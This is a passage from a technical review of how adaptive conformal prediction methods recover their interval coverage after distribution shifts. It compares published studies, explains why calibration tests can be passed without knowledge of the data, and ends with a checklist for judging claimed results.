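All four methods had coverage close to the nominal level on the control streams. On the shifted streams, AgACI and FACI stayed close to it, while SF-OGD and SAOCP fell below it. SAOCP's intervals also tended to vary the most in width, measured by the sum of the changes from one step to the next.

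Susmann and colleagues attribute the low coverage to tuning. SF-OGD and SAOCP require an estimate of the largest error that will occur, and the researchers based it on the first 50 steps, when errors were small. By a rough calculation, SF-OGD would need about 75 steps after the shift to bring its coverage back to 85%, whereas Lorden's bound is less than 2 steps. The 75-step delay would cause about 16 extra misses and lower average coverage over the 450 scored steps by about 3.5 percentage points.

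The researchers did not test ACI with a single step size because they saw no clear way to choose one. They recommended that future papers include simple simulated shifts as a benchmark. Several recent papers do, but most change something other than the spread.

### Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome

Suppose a forecaster refits a regression at every step on the latest 250 steps and sets its interval width from its errors over the same period. When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the errors are large at first and shrink as new data enter the regression. After 250 steps the regression uses only new data, but the interval width still depends on the large errors from those 250 steps. The intervals can therefore stay too wide for up to another 250 steps.

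Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, propose a method called RetroAdj that recalculates the old errors after each refit. For every step in the window, it works out the error that the current regression would have made if it had been fitted without that step. This would normally require hundreds of refits, but for some kinds of regression there is a shortcut:

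error without step *i* = (outcome − fitted value) / (1 − S),

where *S* is the weight that the fitted value at step *i* gives to the outcome at step *i*.

The tests of RetroAdj used two kinds of stream, each 1,000 steps long and repeated 50 times. One followed a linear rule with ten inputs and the other a nonlinear rule with three, and both rules changed at step 251. The change in the linear rule was severe. If a forecaster kept using the exact old rule, the standard deviation of its errors would rise from 0.5 to 2.6, and its coverage would fall to about 25%.

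The table compares RetroAdj with ordinary ACI, which used the same type of regression but left old errors unchanged. The oracle's figures are calculated by taking the paper's noise setting of ½ as a standard deviation, because if it were a variance, RetroAdj's intervals for the nonlinear rule would be too narrow for 90% coverage.

| Method | Linear rule: coverage | Linear rule: width | Nonlinear rule: coverage | Nonlinear rule: width |
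|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI | 95.5% | 4.13 | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| RetroAdj | 90.5% | 2.89 | 90.3% | 2.13 |
| Oracle | 90% | 1.64 | 90% | 1.64 |

RetroAdj's intervals were 30% narrower than ordinary ACI's for the linear rule and 19% narrower for the nonlinear one. Ordinary ACI covered too much on average, which suggests that its main problem was that its intervals narrowed too slowly after the regression had learned the new rule. Part of the difference in width reflects ordinary ACI's higher coverage. With normal errors, raising coverage from 90.5% to 95.5% requires intervals about 20% wider, but ordinary ACI's were 43% wider than RetroAdj's for the linear rule.

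The researchers repeated the comparison with four other ways of adjusting the working level, including versions of SF-OGD and SAOCP. RetroAdj had the narrowest intervals each time, with coverage between 90.1% and 91.3%. SF-OGD and SAOCP did not cover too little here, even without RetroAdj. Jun and Ohn had changed both methods to adjust the working level instead of the half-width, so the methods no longer needed a good guess of the largest error. That may explain why the results differ from those of 2023, although the type of shift was also different.

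Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of steps until coverage returns to the nominal level, but they don't report it. They plot average coverage over the latest 250 steps, a window long enough to hide a short failure.

Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, tested an abrupt shift on a forecaster fitted only once, to the first 500 steps of each 1,500-step stream. Each value was 0.8 times the previous value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. After step 750, the multiplier changed to −0.8.

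After the change, the size of the forecaster's errors depends on the previous value. The forecast is as good as before if that value was 0, but too high by 4.8 on average if it was 3. For 90% coverage, a forecaster that uses the same interval width at every step needs a width of about 9.4. One that adjusts the width to the previous value needs about 6.9 on average, and an oracle that also moves the interval's centre needs 3.29.

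Their method, OLCP, adjusts the width as ACI does but gives more weight to past errors that occurred when the inputs were similar to today's. A second version, OLCP-Hedge, chooses among several definitions of "similar" as it runs. Over 100 repetitions, the two versions covered 90.1% and 90.0% of outcomes on the streams with the change, and their intervals were substantially narrower than ACI's. ACI also covered 90.0%, with an average width of 7.91, close to the 7.85 that a forecaster with one width for all inputs would have if it adapted immediately.

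The study also tested SPCI, which tries to predict the next error from past ones. On streams with a shift, SPCI covered only 77.3% of outcomes, about 13 percentage points below its target. It covered 81.2% on streams without a shift, so the shift accounts for only about 4 of those 13 points.

The control can also be used to estimate a lag for ordinary conformal prediction, which uses the latest 200 errors and no feedback from misses. Its coverage was 90.0% without the shift and 86.9% with it, a difference of 31 misses over the 1,000 scored steps. The old interval would cover about 44% of outcomes after the change, so keeping it for 67 steps would produce the same 31 extra misses. The same calculation doesn't work for ACI, because its later overcoverage cancels out the early misses.

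### Changes in level

Susmann and colleagues also applied the four methods to real forecasts of influenza in the United States. One model's forecasts were too low for much of the 2011–12 season. The intervals widened in both directions to cover the higher outcomes, so their lower ends became unrealistically low.

Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, address this by moving the centre of the interval. Their method, BC-ACI, keeps a running estimate of the forecaster's bias, made up of 95% of the previous estimate and 5% of the latest error. When the estimate is large compared with the usual variation in the errors, BC-ACI adds it to the forecast and subtracts it from the stored errors. Otherwise, it leaves the interval unchanged.

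They simulated streams of 2,000 steps in which the level, the spread or both changed after step 1,000, as well as a control. Each condition had 80 runs, one for each combination of ten sets of random draws, two forecasting models and four forecast distances from 1 to 24 steps ahead. Both methods' intervals contained about 90% of outcomes in every condition. The table gives their interval scores, where lower is better.

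| What changed | ACI | BC-ACI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.08 | 5.09 | +0.2% |
| Level | 6.95 | 6.04 | −13% |
| Spread | 6.77 | 6.79 | +0.4% |
| Level and spread | 10.06 | 8.38 | −17% |

When level and spread both changed, the whole improvement came from a regression on the latest 24 values, which was fitted once and never updated. Its score improved by 32%. The other model's score got slightly worse. That model always forecasts that the next value will equal the last one, so it moves to a new level by itself after one step.

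The size of the gain is uncertain because the description of the data doesn't match the results. Each value is described as 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, with 5 added to everything after the shift. Since the latest value already includes the 5, the regression's next forecast should include about 4 of it, which leaves a bias of about 1, but the paper reports 3.99. With noise of standard deviation 1, an interval that stays around the old centre needs a width of 4.57 to cover 90% of outcomes if the bias is 1, and 10.56 if it is 4. The correct interval has a width of 3.29 in both cases, so BC-ACI has much less to gain if the bias is 1. The paper also describes the change in spread inconsistently, with the variance doubling in the main text and quadrupling in the appendix.

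Lade and colleagues didn't measure how long recovery took. If the bias really was 4, ACI with their settings would need about 30 steps to get one-step coverage back to 85%, and BC-ACI about 12. BC-ACI's intervals would then stay too wide for most of the next 200 steps, because it subtracts the new bias from all 200 stored errors, which makes the errors from before the shift look large.

Long-range forecasts also delay the response to a shift. A forecaster that predicts 24 steps ahead issues its intervals for the first 24 steps after the shift before the shift happens. The paper's main results average over the four forecast distances, so they don't show how much this delay worsens performance.

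BC-ACI made the score worse on three real data sets, by 6%, 8% and 15%. Lade and colleagues describe these losses as not statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests for improvement, which can't rule out harm. They suggest that these data contained no clear shift in level, so the method was following noise.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in level with a forecaster that could only widen its intervals. All the intervals were centred on 0, so a change in the mean simply made the errors larger.

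PID-Expert builds on conformal PID, which is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering. Conformal PID sets the interval's half-width from three signals: whether the latest outcome was a miss, how the number of misses so far compares with the target, and a forecast of the next error's size. Its settings determine how much the first two signals change the half-width. PID-Expert runs 343 versions with different settings and averages their half-widths, giving more weight to versions that have had narrow intervals and few misses.

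In the test with sudden jumps, each stream had 6,000 steps. The mean was close to 0 for the first 2,000 steps, 1.5 standard deviations from 0 for the next 2,000, and close to 0 again for the rest. Within each third, the mean switched sign every 500 steps, which does not affect intervals centred on 0. An interval with 90% coverage before the first jump would have 56% coverage just after it. The study ran 100 repetitions and scored the methods from step 501. The last two columns give the lowest coverage over any 500 consecutive steps, averaged over the repetitions. The oracle's widths are calculated.

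| Method | Width, no shift | Width, jumps | Lowest 500-step coverage, no shift | Lowest 500-step coverage, jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 3.30 | 4.53 | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| AgACI | 3.30 | 4.44 | 87.5% | 84.8% |
| Conformal PID | 3.41 | 4.26 | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| PID-Expert | 3.34 | 4.17 | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| Oracle | 3.29 | 4.12 | – | – |

With jumps, average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.3% for all four methods, but their lowest 500-step coverage differed more. AgACI's lowest was 84.8%, which is 26 more misses than expected. Keeping the old interval for about 76 steps would cause the same number of extra misses. The equivalent is about 40 steps for PID-Expert and 18 for conformal PID. These estimates are rough because the lowest coverage is partly due to chance, as the column without a shift shows.

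The study also included a test with a gradually drifting mean. PID-Expert's intervals were 14% narrower than DtACI's, and their coverage was 89.7% compared with 90.6%. However, all 100 repetitions used the same path for the mean and differed only in the noise around it, so the ranking could be different for another path.

### What faster recovery costs

The PID study shows the tradeoff of adapting quickly most clearly. Conformal PID's intervals were 3.5% wider than DtACI's when the data didn't shift. When the data jumped, they were 6% narrower and coverage dipped less. A user whose data rarely shift might still prefer DtACI.

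Liu and colleagues designed PID-Expert to produce narrower intervals. In simulations with jumps, its intervals were 2% narrower than conformal PID's, but its lowest 500-step coverage was 1.5 percentage points lower.

RetroAdj, OLCP and BC-ACI appear to avoid the trade-off, because they greatly reduced the width and kept coverage near 90% in tests where the point forecast had gone wrong. RetroAdj discards errors that the refitted forecaster would no longer make, OLCP confines the extra width to inputs where the forecast is poor, and BC-ACI moves the forecast itself. None of these adjustments would help in the running example, where only the spread changes. Consistent with this, BC-ACI scored no better than ACI in tests with a change in spread.

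These methods also have drawbacks. When there was no shift, OLCP's intervals were about 1% wider than ACI's in Lai and Raskutti's test. RetroAdj needs more computing time as its window grows. With a window of 250 steps, an update took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary method. With a window of 1,000, it took 27 milliseconds, compared with 0.9. RetroAdj also works only with regression methods that allow the shortcut, which rules out most large neural networks.

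The width savings in these papers are relative to other forecasters, so they give little indication of how much room for improvement remains. RetroAdj's intervals were still 76% wider than the oracle's for the linear rule and 30% wider for the nonlinear one. PID-Expert's were only about 1% wider with jumps, but its test had two shifts in 5,500 scored steps, with long calm periods in which it could settle.

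### Pre-trained and classical models

Tests of pre-trained models usually place the shift inside the model's context, and the model then forecasts from that context. It has to detect from this one stretch of data that the data from before the shift no longer applies, rather than learn this from a series of forecast errors.

A simulation study of TimesFM-3, a later version of the TimesFM foundation model, included a break ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The classical methods' 80% intervals covered 96.6% to 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 82.8% to 88.9% and were about half as wide.

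The classical intervals are probably so wide partly because many classical methods set the width from the average squared error in the history. A single error of 10 standard deviations among 50 ordinary ones raises the estimated standard deviation by about 70%, and an 80% interval then covers about 97% of outcomes. The intervals widen as if the data had become permanently noisier, although the noise around the new level is no larger than it was before the break.

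TimesFM-3 did better here, but it was not reliable in general. Coverage of its 80% intervals ranged from 58.3% to 92.1% across all the scenarios. At the low end, about 42% of observations fell outside the intervals, roughly twice the expected 20%. These figures give coverage for each scenario, so they don't show how many observations the model needs after a break before its intervals are right.

Wang's Noise Titration compares its own model, which was trained for the task, with pre-trained models that had no further training. An advantage for Wang's model could therefore come from its training rather than from a better way of handling uncertainty.

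Neither FinStressTS nor the SynForecast experiment measures how quickly intervals recover. No published test appears to put language-model forecasters through simulated shifts of this kind.

### The tests side by side

| Forecasters | What changed | What the study measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgACI, FACI, SF-OGD and SAOCP | Spread, to 3.5 times its old size | Average coverage and width, steadiness of width | SF-OGD and SAOCP covered too little; AgACI and FACI stayed near the nominal level |
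| RetroAdj and ordinary ACI | Relation between inputs and outcome | Average coverage and width, 250-step coverage | RetroAdj's intervals were 19% to 30% narrower, with coverage close to 90% |
| OLCP, ACI and others | Relation between each value and the next | Average coverage and width, 100-step coverage | OLCP and ACI both covered about 90%; OLCP's intervals were substantially narrower |
| BC-ACI and ACI | Level, spread or both | Average coverage and width, interval score | 13% to 17% better scores when the level changed, no gain when only the spread did |
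| PID-Expert, conformal PID, DtACI and AgACI | Size of the errors, through a change in the mean | Average coverage and width, lowest 500-step coverage | PID methods dipped less and had narrower intervals after jumps; conformal PID was 3.5% wider than DtACI without them |
| TimesFM-3 and classical methods | Level, by ten noise standard deviations | Coverage and width in each scenario | Classical 80% intervals covered 97% to 99.9%; TimesFM-3's covered 83% to 89% at about half the width |

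## When a pass or a failure misleads

Most adaptive methods in published tests have average coverage close to 90%, but a forecaster can pass or fail a test for reasons that have little to do with how well it adapts.

### Passes that come from extra width

A forecaster that always issues plus or minus 3.29 is easy to catch because its intervals on the control stream are twice as wide as the oracle's. Slightly wide intervals are harder to catch. For example, after the standard deviation doubles, the running variance estimate that gives the latest squared error a weight of 6% needs 19 steps to get its coverage back to 85%, so it misses the demanding deadline of 17. If its developer makes every interval 10% wider, it needs only 12 steps and meets the deadline, even though the variance estimate adapts no faster than before. Its intervals are then about 10% wider than the oracle's, which the pass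 mark allows.

The extra width raises coverage on the control stream to about 93%. Before comparing lags, the tester can scale each forecaster's intervals by a constant so that they all cover 90% on a separate set of control streams. The limit on false alarms also helps, because wider intervals reach ±2.88 by chance more often.

Infinite intervals can hide a failure. Suppose a forecaster detects the doubling after 15 steps, issues infinite intervals for the next 100 steps while it collects new errors, and then uses the correct width. Its lag is 15 steps, and if the tester leaves the infinite intervals out of the averages, its width and interval score look the same as if it had switched straight to the correct width.

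In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) proposes a method that issued infinite intervals for up to 17% of the long-range forecasts on one series. Oancea leaves these intervals out of the average scores and acknowledges that the averages therefore omit the method's hardest cases.

Coverage needs a similar correction, since infinite intervals always count as hits. The coverage of the finite intervals alone is

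(overall coverage − share of infinite intervals) / (1 − share of infinite intervals).

If overall coverage is 90% and half the intervals are infinite, the finite ones cover only 80%. For the interval score, the tester can replace each infinite interval with the widest one a user could act on. With a limit of plus or minus 20 in the running example, each replacement would score 40, compared with the oracle's average of 8.25.

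### Passes that come from knowing the test

A developer who knows that the test doubles the standard deviation can design the forecaster for that change. The forecaster that weighs two hidden states recovers quickly from a doubling. If the standard deviation rises to 3 instead, its coverage settles at about 73%. If the standard deviation rises to only 1.5, coverage settles at about 97%, with intervals a third wider than necessary.

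To detect whether a forecaster was tuned to the test, the tester can plot its results against the size of the shift. If it does well at the published size and badly on either side, it probably was. To prevent such tuning, the tester can keep some sizes, dates and kinds of shift secret until the developer has finished the forecaster.

A pre-trained model can gain a similar advantage without anyone intending it, because it may have trained on artificial series from similar generators. Drawing new random test series solves the contamination problem of recorded data, since the model can't have trained on those exact series, but they can still resemble the ones it trained on.

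For example, Dudley and colleagues trained their transformers on sequences with exactly one change, always in the middle third. Suppose a model learned the same rule for streams of 1,000 steps. At the start of the middle third, it would estimate the chance of a change at the next step as about 1 in 334. If nothing had changed by step 650, the estimate would rise to 1 in 17, and one or two large errors would be enough for it to infer a change. It would recover quickly from a shift at that point, but only because the test followed the same rule as its training data.

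On the control stream, such a model's intervals would tend to widen towards the end of the middle third, even though no shift had occurred. The tester can also move the shift to step 200 or step 850, or include two shifts.

A model's familiarity with the generator itself is harder to detect. The tester can run the model on a common generator and an unusual one, using shifts with the same Kullback-Leibler divergence *K*, which makes them equally easy for an optimal detector to find. A much longer lag on the unusual generator suggests that familiarity helped the model on the common one. The unusual series may be harder for other reasons, so the tester should also run an untrained method such as ACI on both for comparison.

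### How a forecaster that knows nothing can pass

Some calibration tests for probability forecasts have a deeper flaw, which theorists have studied since the 1990s. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple example of why calibration is a weak test. In the example, it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

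A forecaster can pass even without knowing the overall frequency of rain. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster can't randomize, the opponent can always make the forecasts miscalibrated, for example by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster can randomize, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. As Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent may know everything else the forecaster knows, but not the result of its random draws.

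Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extends the result far beyond calibration. The main argument takes four steps:

1. Choose any test that a forecaster with the true probabilities would pass with, for example, 95% probability, whatever process produces the data.
2. Suppose Nature has to announce its process first. The forecaster can then issue the true probabilities and pass with 95% probability.
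3. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, states that when both players may randomize, it doesn't matter who announces a strategy first.
4. The forecaster can therefore announce a randomized strategy first and still pass with 95% probability, whatever sequence Nature chooses. That strategy requires no knowledge of the data.

Shmaya proved a similar result for essentially any test that uses only the predictions and the outcomes.

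These theorems depend on three conditions. The tester has no knowledge of the process, so the test must pass correct forecasts for every possible process. The tester also sees only the outcomes and the forecasts issued along the way. Finally, the forecaster knows the test and can randomize.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, including what it would predict after outcomes that never occur.

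Even a tester who knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information may be unable to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, construct a test that works for this case with unlimited data, but show that with finite data an ignorant forecaster can still pass any test that an informed one is likely to pass.

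Passing a test of interval coverage is even easier, because the trivial predictor can reach exactly 90% coverage on any data without randomizing.

### Why comparison with an oracle helps

The condition that the tester knows nothing about the process doesn't hold in a simulated test, because the tester wrote the generator. The test can compare the forecaster with the oracle for that process, so it doesn't need to pass every set of forecasts that would be correct for some other process.

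In the rain example, the natural comparison is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The forecaster that alternates between 100% and 0% scores 0, and the one that always gives 50% scores 0.25. As Foster and Hart explain, the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + variation among days with the same forecast.

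A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring the calibration error close to 0, but reducing the rest of the Brier score requires separating rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

Measuring calibration with a different formula would not help. A scoring rule is proper if the true probabilities give the best expected score, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecaster calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. The tester therefore has to look at the total score.

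The interval score can distinguish a forecaster with correct pooled coverage from one whose intervals are correct at every step. In the running example, a forecaster that always issues plus or minus 2.61 has 90% pooled coverage, but its expected score is 7.05, worse than the oracle's 6.19. Without access to future outcomes, a forecaster can match the oracle on average only by issuing the correct interval at every step.

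*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* describes related results for tests that include more than one forecaster.

One such test, which the 2019 paper attributes to Feinberg and Stewart, checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group issues. If one member of the group knows the true process, an ignorant member can pass only for a mathematically small set of processes. In any simulated test, an oracle can serve as the informed member.

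The tester should also fix the schedule of shifts in advance, so that a difference in scores can't come from a difference in the streams.

The oracle comparison detects when a forecaster has learned too little, but a forecaster that has memorized the generator and its shifts can match the oracle even if it can't adapt to anything else.

### Failures that do not count against the forecaster

A test can require a forecaster to respond sooner than is possible. If the shift starts at step 501 and the forecaster issues its intervals 12 steps ahead, the first interval that can reflect an error from the new distribution is for step 513. The tester should count the time allowed for a response from that step.

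Long feedback delays can reverse the ranking of methods. On Oancea's real series, adaptive methods had the best interval scores one step ahead. At 12 steps ahead, the two best methods were ordinary conformal prediction with a fixed set of calibration errors and a version with a rolling window, neither of which adjusts its working level after misses. A tester who looked only at the 12-step results might conclude that the adaptive methods were badly designed, when the problem was that their feedback arrived too late.

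An adversary with too large a budget can also make a good forecaster fail, as in the example of the hospital that tests only healthy patients. Besides the worst shift, the tester can report the smallest shift that makes the forecaster fail and compare it with past records. However, estimates from records exaggerate how much the spread of errors has varied. If a tester divides 1,000 errors into 20 windows of 50, the largest standard deviation will be about 1.5 times the smallest on average, even if the true spread has not changed.

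It would also be unreasonable to fail a forecaster for missing a very small shift. If the standard deviation rises by 5%, for instance, the old interval still covers 88% of outcomes.

Finally, some failures are due to chance, especially when a test includes many shifts. Suppose a good forecaster has a 5% chance of failing each of the 18 shifts in the earlier design. If the results were independent, it would have a 60% chance of failing at least one. The tester can check whether a failure was due to chance by rerunning that shift with new random draws.

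Correcting for the number of significance tests can substantially change the results of a comparison. Oancea's study compared its method with six others on 48 series, for a total of 288 tests. Before any correction, the method was significantly better in 47 tests and significantly worse in 47. After the strictest correction, it was significantly better in 17 and significantly worse in 9.

### Do simulated results carry over to real data?

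Oancea tested the same seven methods on real and simulated data. The proposed method, DRACP, gives more weight to past errors that are recent or come from similar conditions, and adjusts its working level after hits and misses. Of the 48 real series, 28 cover European inflation, 13 cover the US economy and energy, and 7 cover financial markets. One of the seven simulated processes has no shift. The others have a change in the inputs, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, an abrupt drift, a gradual drift, switches between regimes, or a combination.

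All methods used the same point forecasts and aimed for 90% coverage. The table shows their results for one-step-ahead forecasts, ranked by interval score from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The ranks on simulated data, except DRACP's, were calculated from the study's rounded scores.

| Method | Lowest coverage on any simulated process | Real series with coverage below 80% | Average rank, simulated | Average rank, real |
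|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAOCP | 84% | 5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| FACI | 89% | 0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| DRACP | 90% | 0 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| ACI | 90% | 1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Conformal PID | 90% | 20 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Rolling window | 84% | 16 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Fixed calibration errors | 42% | 22 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The methods ranked differently on simulated and real data. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about −0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. DRACP had the worst average rank on simulated data but the third best on real data. Part of the disagreement is noise, because many simulated scores were almost equal. For example, on the process without a shift, every method except DRACP scored between 4.83 and 4.88.

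The methods did not rank consistently on real data either. The correlation between their ranks for inflation and for financial markets is about −0.2. SAOCP was clearly the best for inflation but the second worst for financial markets. Using results from one kind of real data to predict how methods will rank on another can therefore be as unreliable as using a simulation.

Coverage results carried over better from simulations to real data. The three methods whose coverage fell below 85% on a simulated process also fell below 80% on at least five real series. Of the four methods that stayed close to 90% in every simulation, three were also reliable on real data. The fourth, conformal PID, covered less than 80% of outcomes on 20 real series.

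One possible reason is the scale of the data. Conformal PID adjusts the half-width of its intervals directly, so a correction that suits one series may be far too small for another. Its lowest coverage on any real series, 65.5%, was the same as the rolling window's, which is consistent with the correction having almost no effect. The simulated processes were all variations on one basic process, so they might not have revealed this problem. A tester could check for it by multiplying the simulated outcomes by 100 and rerunning the method with the same settings.

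### Primary evidence or supplement?

Oancea treats the simulations as a supplement to the real data. The simulated shifts were smooth and simple enough that a single adjustment to the working level could track them, so DRACP's more complicated weighting helped little and added noise. Real shifts are irregular, and several things can change at once.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and it favours the method Oancea proposes. DRACP also came last on the simulated process that combined several shifts, where its weighting should have helped most. Oancea reports this and calls the gap between the real and simulated results the paper's most important open question.

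The case for treating simulation as primary evidence is that the tester knows the cause of a failure and can repeat it. Oancea ran each simulation 20 times, with new data each time. On the real series, the repeated runs changed only the random choices made in fitting the models, because the history was fixed. The 28 inflation series also went through the same 2021–23 price surge, so they are not 28 independent tests. Nobody can tell from the real data alone why conformal PID failed.

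Simulation is better evidence of how fast a forecaster adapts to a particular change, but past inflation data are better for judging which method will produce better inflation intervals. In Oancea's study, poor coverage in simulation was a good reason to distrust a method, while good coverage only justified testing it on real data. This is one study of seven methods, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

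### The pandemic as a natural shift

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used COVID-19 to study a sudden real-world change. The models predicted categories, such as the payment terms of a sales order, so they produced prediction sets instead of intervals. A prediction set is a list of categories that should contain the correct one with a stated probability, here 90%.

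Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, used data from February to July to set the size of the prediction sets, and tested the models on later data. Coverage fell in every task, by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points.

As a control, Lee repeated the procedure with training data from 2018 and test data from late 2019. Coverage fell by no more than 2 points in any task. This makes the pandemic a likely cause of the larger falls, but the control is weaker than a simulated one because its data and the length of its training period differed from those in the original test. Two of the worst models also relied mainly on document numbers, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and the test data.

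Standard methods for detecting shifts raised an alarm for all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was a poor guide to the damage. The damage was more closely related to how much a model relied on a single input. Lee proposes a warning when one input accounts for more than 40% of total input importance. That threshold came from the study's own tasks, and on outside data it caught only one of the two serious failures.

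ACI restored much of the lost coverage in the three worst tasks, but it made the prediction sets much larger. In one task, they grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible categories. Sets that large are almost as useless as an infinite interval, yet they would have passed a test that measured only coverage.

The study also shows why one run isn't enough. Lee trained 50 models for each task with different random seeds. On one task, average coverage after the shift was 73%, but the median was 90%, because most models did well and a few failed badly.

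### Checking someone else's claimed pass

A reader who wants to know whether a forecaster's pass means much can check the following points.

1. **Control stream.** Look for results on the same streams without the shift. If coverage there is well above 90%, the forecaster may owe its short lag to extra width.
2. **Coverage over time.** Look for coverage at each step since the shift. Pooled coverage can stay close to 90% through a serious failure.
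3. **Infinite intervals.** Find out how many there were and whether the averages include them.
4. **Width.** Compare it with the oracle's width. Being narrower than a rival's intervals proves little if the rival's are far too wide.
5. **Lag.** Compare it with Lorden's bound. If the lag is far below the bound and false alarms are rare, suspect a leak or advance knowledge of the shift.
6. **Choice of shifts.** Find out whether the developer knew the sizes and dates before finishing the forecaster, and whether it was tested on any others.
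7. **Training data.** For a pre-trained model, ask which artificial series it trained on and how it does on an unfamiliar generator.
8. **Point forecasts.** If the claim is about a method for setting interval width, make sure its rivals used the same point forecasts.
9. **Repetition.** Check how many streams the tester used, how many shifts and measures they tried, and whether they scored the worst shift again on new draws.
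10. **Relevance.** Compare the size, kind and frequency of the shifts with records from the intended use.
11. **Real data.** Look at the lowest coverage on any series as well as the average. For conformal PID in Oancea's study, the average was 82.5% and the lowest was 65.5%.
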